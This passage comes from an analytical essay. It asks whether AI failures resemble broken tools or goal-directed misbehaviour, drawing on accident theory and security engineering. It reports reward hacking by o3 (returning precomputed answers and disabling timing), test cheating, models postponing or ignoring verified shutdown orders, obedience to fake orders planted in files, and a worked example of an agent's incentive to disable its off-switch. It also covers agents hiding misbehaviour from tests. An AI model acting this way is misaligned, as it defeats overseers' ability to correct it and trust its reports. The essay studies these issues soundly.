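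27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500,

or $1,445 per patient. Since no program could meet both goals, the agents had to decide how far to sacrifice one for the other.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the team's programs caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 or less for the other two. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

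Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help when others are present. Single agents more often ran the finished program on real data, discovered that it missed patients and tried to fix it. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned parts. The researchers then tried different ways of organising the team. These are some of the results for sepsis, averaged across the models:

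| Arrangement | Extra share of sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Extra share left after allowing for testing, discovery and attempted fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 14 points |
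| Team with a safety lead and a specification | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was one of the coders, with authority to change any part of the program. The written specification seems instead to have made coders more cautious within their own parts. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy across the tasks. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either.

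The right-hand column is less certain than the middle one. Another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour from transcripts and had to support its labels with quotations, but it knew how each run had turned out, which could have made the labels fit the results too neatly. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently helped explain the gap for only one model. The benefit of a safety lead is better established, because the researchers introduced the lead themselves and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

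This is good evidence for part of the organisational view, because the model stayed the same while safety changed with how the researchers divided the work. The success of a lead with real authority also fits what Kroll and colleagues say about critics. But the agents had no careers or profits to protect, so the experiment does not test their claims about corporate incentives. It offers little support for Perrow, since the failures did not require a surprising interaction. They happened because nobody had checked the whole program, or because a check had found problems that nobody fixed.

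The gap also depended on the model, ranging from 1 to 59 points, and the best arrangements worked by bringing out behaviour that a single agent already showed. If the agents had been indifferent to patients, making one of them safety lead would probably have achieved much less. This is a problem for Kroll and colleagues' rejection of risk "from AI" as a separate subject. They reasonably worry that the phrase draws attention away from organisations, but risks that arise from interactions still depend partly on what each component does.

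### AI as a normal technology

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor present AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that a "normal" technology need not be mundane or predictable. Electricity was normal in their sense, and it transformed society.

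Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will keep getting more capable. They would rather prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous power than try, as many safety researchers do, to make sure that very powerful systems have the right aims. They borrow circuit breakers, which stop a system when it crosses a set threshold, and the security principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires. They also want society to be resilient, so that it can limit harm and recover from it. A well-defended power station is harder to damage whether the threat is a criminal, a software bug or a misaligned agent. This is the most attractive part of their argument, because defenders do not need to know in advance which threat they will face.

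Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative" because the true risk may be zero, and further research could settle whether it is. They imagine a robot asked to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it stole them or ignored traffic laws, its developers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem that developers can address by examining a model's internal workings and using other AI systems to detect deception.

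On one view, misalignment differs from an accident because a misaligned system does what it was designed or told to do, even though that isn't what people intended. But Leveson holds that accidents can happen without any part failing, so harm from misalignment could be an accident too.

In 2026, AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their newsletter with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admitted that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. This weakens the paperclip argument, which relies on tests to expose dangerous behaviour before it can do much damage.

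But Narayanan and Kapoor also think the incidents support their view that problems will emerge gradually. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. That is encouraging, although people could not have learned about any incident that an agent hid successfully. Narayanan and Kapoor now want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and argue that spending more on controls would achieve more than spending more on alignment.

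AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control without alignment is enough and objects to giving "speculative" risks a low priority. Uncertainty about whether a risk exists is not evidence that it is small. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. The astronomers kept measuring until they knew more, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise recommend more research on AI risks. If catastrophic misalignment is speculative, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, that is a good reason to investigate it but a poor reason to put off preparing for it.

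Resilience also takes time to build. Perrow wanted society to redesign or abandon its most dangerous systems, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) argues that society can also accept some accidents and learn from them. It compares one of the 2026 incidents to the Morris worm, a student's program that spread out of control in 1988 and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. The worm led to the first computer emergency response team, which began with four part-time workers. Building a wider network of such teams took about 15 more years.

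That approach depends on surviving the first accidents and learning from them quickly enough. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that organisations' slow adoption of AI does not prevent attackers from using it sooner, and that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

### How much of the analogy these arguments need

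Perrow's theory and the organisational argument are both about accidents, and neither depends on the three claims in the broken-tool analogy. Both could hold even if the analogy failed completely. In Perrow's theory, parts can interact in surprising ways whether or not they have lost abilities, and whether or not some of them pursue goals. In the sepsis experiment, which supports the organisational argument, the teams could still build a working program. Their programs missed more patients but also saved more money.

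Rejecting the idea of risk "from AI" also requires the analogy's second and third claims, that nothing in the model selects harm and that nothing in it works against correction. If both were true, it would be reasonable to look only at the model's surroundings.

Narayanan and Kapoor depend on the analogy most. They expect that in open-ended settings, agents trained to maximise a single badly chosen objective would be more ineffective than dangerous. This is close to the claim that a system loses abilities when it breaks. They also need a weak form of the claim about repair, because they accept that an AI system may deceive its developers but expect the developers to detect and correct this in time. They don't need the second claim, or the "hot mess" theory that capable AI will fail in scattered ways, because good security keeps an agent out whether or not it deliberately chose where to try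 to get in.

### Whether accident research can deal with planning

The main objection to relying on accident research is that engineers developed many of its methods for parts that do not plan. In the Swiss cheese example, each of four independent defences has a hole on one day in ten, so a random fault gets through all four about once in 27 years. An agent that can pass one defence, keep its progress and wait for a hole in the next will need about 40 days. An analyst who multiplied the four probabilities would badly underestimate the danger from such an agent.

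One reply is that human operators plan too, and accident theory has always included them. Kroll and colleagues call people "often the most hazardous components" of a system. Rasmussen's workers looked for easier ways to do their jobs, and the technician in Arkansas found a way to force through an installation that was failing for a reason. Leveson's controllers all have goals, and an analyst using STPA identifies which commands would be unsafe before considering why anyone would give them. The analyst can put an AI agent in the diagram where an operator would normally go.

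This reply shows that accident theory can account for planning, but it is less convincing for an agent whose aims conflict with safety. Kroll and colleagues recommend assuming that operators are trying in good faith to avoid failure. That is usually sensible for pilots, who would die in the crash themselves. It does not fit employees who deliberately defeat safeguards, so organisations tend to have security staff deal with them. Narayanan and Kapoor are right to borrow from computer security for the same reason.

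An agent may also try many more ways around a safeguard than a technician would. If a company uses a second copy of the same model to check the first, both may have the same unwanted goal, which would be a common-cause failure. Analysts could extend STPA by asking what a controller would do if it pursued a goal its designers did not intend. The value of this extension depends on whether AI agents develop such goals and whether they work against people who try to correct them.

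## The case that systems with goals do not fail like broken tools

*AI incompetence often comes from misalignment*, a blog post from Thing of Things, describes two military drones that might shoot a child. The first aims at a soldier and misses. The second has learned to shoot people in hats, because all the soldiers in its training data wore hats and the civilians did not. The post considers the first drone much safer because it kills civilians only by coincidence. Better aim would improve the first drone but make the second one deadlier.

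People who reject the broken-tool analogy dispute the idea that a system loses its abilities when it breaks. They also argue that a system with goals may work against its own repair.

### Skill and aim

The person holding a hammer supplies the aim, so the hammer can only fail by hammering badly. A system that chooses its own actions needs both skill and an aim, and either can go wrong while the other is fine.

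The best-known demonstration comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Langosco, Koch and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to train agents to play a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only thing that earns points. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

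An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it fairly often. In a follow-up study, *CoinRun* (2023), a baseline agent got the coin 55.5% of the time and a normally trained agent did only 3.63 percentage points better, perhaps just because it was better at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues also made the wall at the end of the level passable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so it had apparently learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

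In another of their games, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they had no use for.

Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. A system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. To separate it from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues ask whether a system that earns little reward still behaves as if it had a goal, which they express as

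P(path | some goal) > P(path | fixed rule).

Each side is an average over the goals or rules the analyst considers possible. In a small grid world, the researchers examined two failures. When they moved the target, one program went efficiently to the target's old position, and the calculation gave a 99.99% probability that it was pursuing a goal. When they moved the starting point instead, another program got lost, and the probability that it was pursuing a goal was 7%. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

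Training can teach skills more reliably than goals. An agent that misjudges a jump dies wherever the coin is, but "get the coin" and "go right" earned exactly the same reward in training. The reward therefore did not favor getting the coin, and going right was probably easier to learn. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes a similar theoretical point, citing a proof that an agent that performs well under a wide range of conditions must have learned how its environment works. But the proof takes the agent's goal as given, so it does not guarantee that the agent has learned the goal its developers wanted.

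### The same split in language models

In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a version of CoinRun for language models. They trained models on multiple-choice maths problems in which the right answer was always option A, then tested them with the options shuffled. One small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, chose A 99% of the time and got 26% of the answers right, about the same as guessing. The same model scored 67% when the options had also been shuffled during training.

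Some models still worked out the correct number in their written reasoning, then chose A anyway. For the slightly larger Qwen2.5-3B, another model acting as a judge found this pattern in 66% of answers, while a simpler check that looked for the right number in the reasoning found it in 19%. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and the largest Qwen models mostly avoided it. But a score of 26% would have suggested that a model could not do arithmetic, and that conclusion would often have been wrong.

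More capable models have shown a similar split on tasks that researchers did not design to produce it. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes asking OpenAI's o3 to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead, o3 found the answer the scoring software had already computed, returned it, and disabled a step needed to time the program properly. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the intended task. When METR asked o3 whether its plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, instructions not to cheat made almost no difference.

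Earlier cases of reward hacking were easier to explain by ignorance. METR gives the example of an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners with no general knowledge of what people wanted from the game. o3, by contrast, could describe what users wanted and still did something else. METR adds that the cheating it saw was relatively harmless and easy to spot, and that a model may treat some of these tests as games in which tricks are allowed.

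It is unclear whether making models more capable will solve the problem. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' performance on visible and hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two, but even the strongest had a gap. *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which gives models tests that they can pass only by cheating, found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time in one setting.

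The two results are compatible. A model that programs better has less need to cheat when an honest solution exists, which probably explains much of the improvement on SpecBench. ImpossibleBench removes the honest solution, so it better indicates what a model does when it cannot get the score through skill alone.

Some writers stretch the idea of misaligned aims too far. Thing of Things counts AI "hallucinations" as misalignment, on the grounds that training rewards a lucky guess more than "I don't know". A reader objected that any buggy program would then count as misaligned. The objection has some force, because conventional software can also do the wrong thing competently. The Mars Polar Lander's engines, for example, shut down exactly as commanded. But the lander's software gave a single wrong command, while the CoinRun agent could navigate new levels to the wrong place. Skill makes a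 wrong aim more dangerous because it lets the system keep pursuing that aim as circumstances change.

### A reversed sign

A coding error at OpenAI showed how completely a system's aim can fail without affecting its skill. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, were training a language model to continue stories in a positive and happy way. People compared possible continuations, and a second model learned to predict their preferences. The language model was then supposed to maximise

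r − βd,

where r is the predicted rating, d measures how far the model has drifted from ordinary text, and β sets how much the drift matters. Without the second term, a model can earn high ratings with strings of nonsense.

A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, because the penalty for drifting would have become a reward. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty, so drifting was still penalised. In effect the model maximised −r − βd, which meant writing the worst-rated text it could in natural English. The instructions told people to give sexually explicit passages very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening.

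The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the training had finished. They suggested giving the people who rate the text something like the cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the production line.

The bug is good evidence against the claim that a broken system loses its abilities. The model wrote fluently, and the raters' careful instructions about what to avoid steered it toward those very things. But the bug is not evidence against the claim that broken systems are passive during repair, because the researchers could correct the sign and train again, and the model did nothing to stop them.

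### Correction as an obstacle

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compares AI with a nuclear accident. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to spread or to avoid being cleaned up. Carlsmith argues that a capable agent with the wrong objectives might try to spread and to avoid being stopped, because people who want to stop it stand in the way of those objectives.

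In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky uses "aim" in the sense that a chess program aims for checkmate, by comparing possible moves and favouring those more likely to lead there. An agent that plans this way about the real world may predict that it will achieve less if someone switches it off. Preventing this is then a useful step towards almost any aim, which is one part of the instrumental convergence thesis. The argument does not require the agent to feel anger or fear death. Retraining poses a similar problem, because an agent that expects to have a different goal afterwards will still judge that prospect by its current goal.

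The strength of the incentive depends heavily on how far ahead the agent's goal extends. Suppose an agent earns one point for each day that a factory runs under its control, and its owner plans to switch it off tonight. The agent can try to disable the switch, which has a 50% chance of working but loses it two points either way. If only the next three days count towards its goal, trying gains it 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points on average, which is less than the two it loses. If the whole next year counts, the average gain is about 182 points.

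The example builds in several assumptions: the agent knows about the switch, can do something about it, cares about results after tonight, and gives no weight to what its owner wants. If the last assumption is false, the incentive may disappear. Karnofsky states further assumptions, including that developers train ambitious systems by trial and error and that they take no specific measures against the problem. Carlsmith accepts the basic argument but first put the chance of an AI catastrophe of this kind by 2070 at only about 5%, which he later raised to more than 10%.

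Giving a system a harmless goal may not be enough to make it safe. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the possibility of human override as a disadvantage to an agent, whatever its goal. It argues that goal misgeneralization can turn a goal about human welfare into one that gives the agent an incentive to avoid override.

#### What current models do when told to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven recent models by inserting an order to stop into the record of a half-finished task. The models could check a digital signature to confirm the order was genuine. In 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply 0.8% to 3.6% of the time, depending on the type of task. The highest failure rate was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on one set of tasks.

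Sometimes a model refused to shut down after confirming the order's signature. Kimi K3 verified one order but postponed the shutdown because its work was "complete and unsubmitted". When warned that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, it wrote that it needed to apply the fix quickly. These answers fit the prediction that an agent will treat an interruption as an obstacle to its task. Models resisted least when the order said the task itself had been cancelled, as one would expect if they often refused because their work was unfinished.

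But the experiment supports only a mild version of the argument. Most models complied almost every time. Many of those that did not comply simply carried on, and on one set of tasks about half of the non-compliant responses gave no reason. The researchers tested only how models responded to an order, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model would plan ahead to prevent one.

A model that stops whenever it reads an order to stop will also obey fake orders. In a version of the test without signatures, Biyani and colleagues hid fake orders in files that the models read as they worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32. Anthropic's Fable 5 obeyed only one, but it ignored 23% of genuine orders on the same type of task. With signatures available, it ignored no genuine orders on those tasks. Some apparent resistance therefore comes from reasonable doubt about who is giving the order.

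Developers may also be able to design goals that do not reward resisting changes. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to rewrite a goal so that an agent accepts changes to it. In one experiment, three language models had to make a program pass tests, and they cheated about 90% of the time. With the rewritten goal in their instructions, they no longer tried to avoid being shut down for cheating. The result is encouraging, though instructions are easier to change than a goal a model acquired in training.

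Concealment can also hinder repair. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of them involved both exceeding the task and some form of deception. An engineer therefore cannot always rely on an agent's own account of a fault. METR collected only cases where something had gone wrong, so the list does not show how common such behaviour is.

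### Random faults and adversaries

Engineers already have a way to plan for parts that give misleading information. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), the computer scientists Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals surrounding a city who must agree on a plan by messenger, though some may be traitors.

Suppose a commander orders two lieutenants to attack, and one lieutenant, a traitor, tells the other that the order was to retreat. The loyal lieutenant has now heard "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from the colleague. He would have heard the same if the commander were the traitor and had sent two different orders, so he cannot tell whom to believe. Lamport and his colleagues proved that a group needs at least 3m + 1 members to cope with m traitors, or four members for a single traitor. If a faulty computer simply goes silent, one working backup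 is enough. (Signatures that nobody can forge make the problem easier, because a lieutenant can then no longer misreport an order.)

A damaged circuit can cause a Byzantine fault without any malice, by sending one reading to one computer and a different reading to another. Engineers who design for the worst possible behaviour therefore don't have to settle whether a part has intentions. This makes the approach useful for AI, because people disagree about whether AI systems have intentions.

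Roger Needham and Ross Anderson, security researchers at Cambridge, distinguished bad luck from an opponent in *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995). Ordinary engineers prepare for Murphy's law, which says that anything that can go wrong eventually will. Designers of secure communications have to assume that someone controls the network and will read, alter or replay messages at the worst possible moment. Anderson and Needham compared this to programming a computer run by Satan.

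Testing gives much less assurance against an opponent than against bad luck. Suppose a program accepts any 12-digit code, which allows a trillion inputs, and engineers try a million of them at random without a failure. If a fraction p of all inputs is bad, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)^1,000,000.

This falls to 5% when p is about three in a million, so the engineers can be fairly confident that fewer than three inputs in a million are bad. That may be good enough if customers also enter codes at random. But with a trillion possible inputs, that rate could still mean three million bad ones, and an attacker needs to find only one of them.

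Suppose a system accepts any 12-digit input and fails on exactly one. A million random tests have a one-in-a-million chance of finding it. If an attacker can tell when each digit is correct, as a thief might feel a click in a combination lock, they need at most ten attempts per digit, or 120 in total.

An AI agent could search for weaknesses in this way if it wanted to get past a safeguard. It could also defeat the tests by behaving badly only when it believes that nobody is testing it. Engineers would then learn very little from a million passes about how it behaves outside the tests. Biyani and colleagues partly address this problem by using recordings of real programming sessions, which outside judges found harder to recognise as tests than standard benchmark tasks.

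Neither calculation shows that any particular agent is an adversary. Assuming that every system is one would be expensive, and usually wasteful for a payroll program. The case for treating an agent as an adversary is strongest when it can plan, has access to its own safeguards, and could do serious harm if it got past them.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares take from engineering

The people most worried about AI also draw on the study of engineering failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that nobody currently knows how to build an AI far more capable than humans without disaster. They support this with examples from space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. The book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 10*, describes the task as getting useful work from such a system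 "reliably and without causing a catastrophe".

Yudkowsky and Soares use space probes to show how hard it is to get a machine right when nobody can reach it after launch. Engineers test a probe on the ground, but conditions in space are different, and one missed error can end the mission. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same gap will separate an AI that is too weak to escape human control from one that is strong enough to do so. Developers can only test the weaker AI, but they need the stronger one to work.

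The reactor comparison is about speed and narrow margins. A chain reaction grows when each fission causes, on average, more than one other. Operators can control it because about 0.65% of the neutrons from uranium fuel appear late, typically after seconds. If the reaction can grow without those late neutrons, power can multiply in a fraction of a second, too fast for anyone to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares expect people to have similarly little time to respond if AI systems begin to improve their successors. They also take a lesson from computer security, that a clever opponent will find the rare conditions a designer overlooked.

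People lose control of space probes and nuclear reactors, even though these machines do not oppose their engineers. If passive machines are this hard to get right, an AI system that resists correction should be harder. This argument does not assume that AI fails like a broken tool.

Engineers can sometimes repair space probes from Earth, which weakens the comparison with AI. In 2024 NASA restored Voyager 1, about 24 billion kilometres away, by moving code from a failed memory chip to other parts of its memory. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that Voyager accepted the new software, whereas a misaligned AI probably would not. Their choice of examples is a bigger problem, because airliners are also complex, fast and unforgiving, and engineers have made them very safe, though largely by learning from crashes. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether AI developers will also be able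 to survive their failures and learn from them.

### Whether training and repair answer the argument

Some people who warn about AI risk treat a system's goal as a random draw from the huge range of possible goals, very few of which include human welfare. Critics reply that developers train systems towards particular behaviour, often starting from a lot of human writing, rather than drawing goals at random.

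*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some support for the critics. Brown and Young trained agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then offered them pairs of objects that they had not had to choose between in training. Each agent chose consistently enough that a simple ranking of the objects correctly predicted, about 90% of the time, which of two it would prefer. A model of the training process could also predict these preferences from what the agent had learned earlier. If that holds for larger systems, developers may be able to forecast a wrong goal before release.

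But a predictable goal can still be the wrong one. The agents in the mazes tended to prefer shape to colour, though their training did not require it. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour substitute goals that are easier to learn than the intended one, or that an agent achieves more often. This makes a completely arbitrary goal less likely, but also means that developers should expect some errors to be systematic.

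The other main objection is that engineers correct faults as they find them. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level taught an agent to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains that small changes like these matter because the danger is greatest when training contains almost no situations in which the intended goal and its substitute lead to different behaviour.

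These remedies work best when someone has already identified the substitute. The researchers knew to move the coin, but the developers of a general-purpose agent may not know which of many accidental patterns it has learned.

Later training can also leave part of a fault in place. After Mishra and colleagues retrained their models with shuffled answers, Qwen2.5-3B recovered almost completely on the maths problems. But in a small test of 50 questions from other subjects, two of the three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B still chose A about 84% of the time. In the maze experiments, Brown and Young found that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after a second stage with a different goal. Nothing in either experiment suggests that the systems were defending their old goals.

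Repair can make a fault harder to find. METR warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, training will favour whatever cheating the monitor misses. The model need not plan this, just as bacteria do not plan to become resistant to antibiotics. METR recommends using the monitor to find and close loopholes in the scoring, instead of punishing the model for being caught. Engineers can still correct such a system, but the disappearance of a symptom no longer proves that the repair worked.

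## Whether AI errors are scattered or consistent

The CoinRun agent made the same mistake on level after level, running past the coin to the end. Other AI errors disappear when someone asks the same question again. A consistent error may come from a wrong aim, which a capable system can pursue skilfully. Scattered errors seem to fit the broken-tool analogy better, because they look more like the slips of a worn machine and make it less likely that any part of the system is aiming at the harm.

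### The hot mess theory

Many warnings about AI describe a very intelligent system that consistently pursues one wrong goal. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine learning researcher then at Google, doubted that intelligence and consistency go together. People are apparently the cleverest animals on Earth, yet they change their minds and sabotage their own plans. Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory", which holds that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent. An agent is coherent here if it behaves as if it were pursuing a single, fixed set of goals.

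Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea with a small survey of scientists. Four of them listed machine learning models, non-human organisms, famous people and institutions, 60 entries in all. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. None of them knew the hypothesis, and each saw the list in a random order. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

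The survey is weak evidence, and Sohl-Dickstein himself calls it a pilot. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not have been judging coherence by the same standard. People may also find a clever animal's behaviour harder to interpret. A crow could be as coherent as a sea anemone and still look more erratic because we understand less of what it does.

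If the theory is right, developers should get more warning of trouble, because an incoherent model is visibly unreliable throughout its development. A coherent model with a slightly wrong goal may cooperate until its goal conflicts with its users' interests. But Sohl-Dickstein points out that an agent can become more effective even as it becomes less coherent. Its effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently, so if capability grows tenfold while that fraction falls from 80% to 40%, the agent becomes five times as effective. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub therefore thinks it is more useful to ask how much a system influences its surroundings than how coherent it is.

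### Bias and variance

A rifle with a bent sight puts every shot in the same wrong place, while a loose barrel scatters the shots around the target. Statisticians call the first kind of error bias and the second variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this distinction to test the theory on AI models, with Sohl-Dickstein as one of the authors. They gave a model the same question many times and divided its error into two parts:

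error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much the individual answers differ from that average. The share of error that comes from variance is the error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

For a set of questions, the researchers add up the variance in the model's answers and divide it by the total error. The result is 0 if the model always gives the same wrong answer, and 1 if its answers vary but are correct on average.

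Suppose a question has four options, of which A is correct. We can write the correct answer as (1, 0, 0, 0) and a choice of B as (0, 1, 0, 0). The squared error is the sum of the squared differences, so any wrong choice has an error of 1 + 1 = 2 and the right choice has an error of 0. Now take a model that is right half the time and otherwise chooses evenly among B, C and D. Its average answer is (1/2, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6), which gives

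error = 1/2 × 2 = 1

bias² = (1/2)² + 3 × (1/6)² = 1/3

variance = 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

Its error-incoherence is therefore 2/3. The same method gives these results for other models:

| What the model does | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chooses evenly among B, C and D | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Is right half the time, otherwise evenly wrong | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
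| Is right 99% of the time, otherwise always chooses B | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

A model that picks at random among the wrong options scores only 1/3, because it consistently avoids the right one. The last row is more important for safety, because that model fails in exactly the same way every time, yet 99% of its error counts as variance. When a model rarely fails at a task, its error-incoherence will be high even if every failure is the same harmful act. If an agent ignored one shutdown order in fifty, always for the same reason, its errors would look almost entirely scattered by this measure.

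Hägele and colleagues mainly use a related formula based on logarithms, but they report similar patterns with squared error.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the Qwen3 family of open models. All are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The benchmarks included hard science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU) and real software bugs (SWE-bench). The researchers generally collected at least 30 attempts per question. On GPQA and MMLU, they asked each question three times after each of ten different sets of sample questions. On SWE-bench, they recorded each attempt as a list of the tests that the repaired program passed and failed.

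On every task, variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned longer or took more actions. Difficulty could explain some of this, since models reason longer about harder questions. So Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. The longer attempts still had much higher error-incoherence, although both halves were about equally accurate.

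That comparison holds the question fixed, so it is good evidence that length matters apart from difficulty. It does not establish that long reasoning causes the scatter, because a model may write more on the attempts where its reasoning has become confused. When Hägele and colleagues gave the models a larger reasoning budget, error-incoherence fell slightly for all except Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that a larger budget gives a model more chance to detect a mistake and backtrack.

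They also asked the models about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. Sonnet 4 answered one question about being disconnected differently almost every time. This is weak evidence against a fixed wish to stay switched on, because the models were describing their own behaviour. The shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues are more informative on this point because they recorded what models did in the middle of a task.

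### Whether larger models are more scattered

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models make more consistent errors. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and sorted the general knowledge questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, but the trend was noisy.

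*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, treats the rising trends for Qwen3 as noise. It adds that in another model family, Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell as the models got larger on four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. On these benchmarks, larger models' errors were more often consistent than scattered, the opposite of what the hot mess theory predicts.

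A clearer rise came from an artificial task, in which Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where x is the current position, b is the lowest point and the matrix A sets the shape. They chose an A that makes the surface a long, narrow valley, where it is easy to step in a poor direction. The networks learned from many examples of correct steps. In the test they started at a new position and had to follow their own steps, so an early mistake affected everything after it. The larger networks finished closer to the lowest point, and bias fell much faster than variance as the networks grew. Hägele and colleagues conclude that a network learns the correct objective sooner than it learns to carry out a long series of steps reliably.

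But the small networks' bias probably had little to do with objectives. After a certain number of steps they could no longer follow the correct path and got stuck, so their average finishing point was wrong. This counts as bias, even though they were not seeking some other point. The LessWrong post objects that bias from a lack of ability is different from bias from a tendency to do something else. The objection is strong because a wrong aim is dangerous when a system has the skill to pursue it. The stuck networks lacked that skill and, as far as anyone can tell, had no other aim.

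Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect scattered errors. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, one whose state changes step by step according to a rule. Only a tiny fraction of possible dynamical systems optimise a fixed goal, so they think AI will not come to do so without considerable effort.

In reply, the LessWrong post quotes a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare among all possible systems, but language models produce it because developers train them to, rather than picking systems at random. AI companies now also put a great deal of effort into training models to finish long tasks. The same reply applies to warnings that treat an AI system's goal as a random draw from all possible goals.

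### What the share of error leaves out

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the total error falls. Suppose an old model has a bias² of 0.6 and a variance of 0.4, and a new one has 0.1 and 0.2. Error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, although the variance has halved and the total error has fallen by 70%. The LessWrong post gives the extreme example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which would be almost perfectly "incoherent" and almost never wrong. A rock is perfectly coherent on the same measure. Hägele and colleagues state plainly that their measure is relative, but a reader who sees that advanced models are "more incoherent" could easily think that they are becoming more confused.

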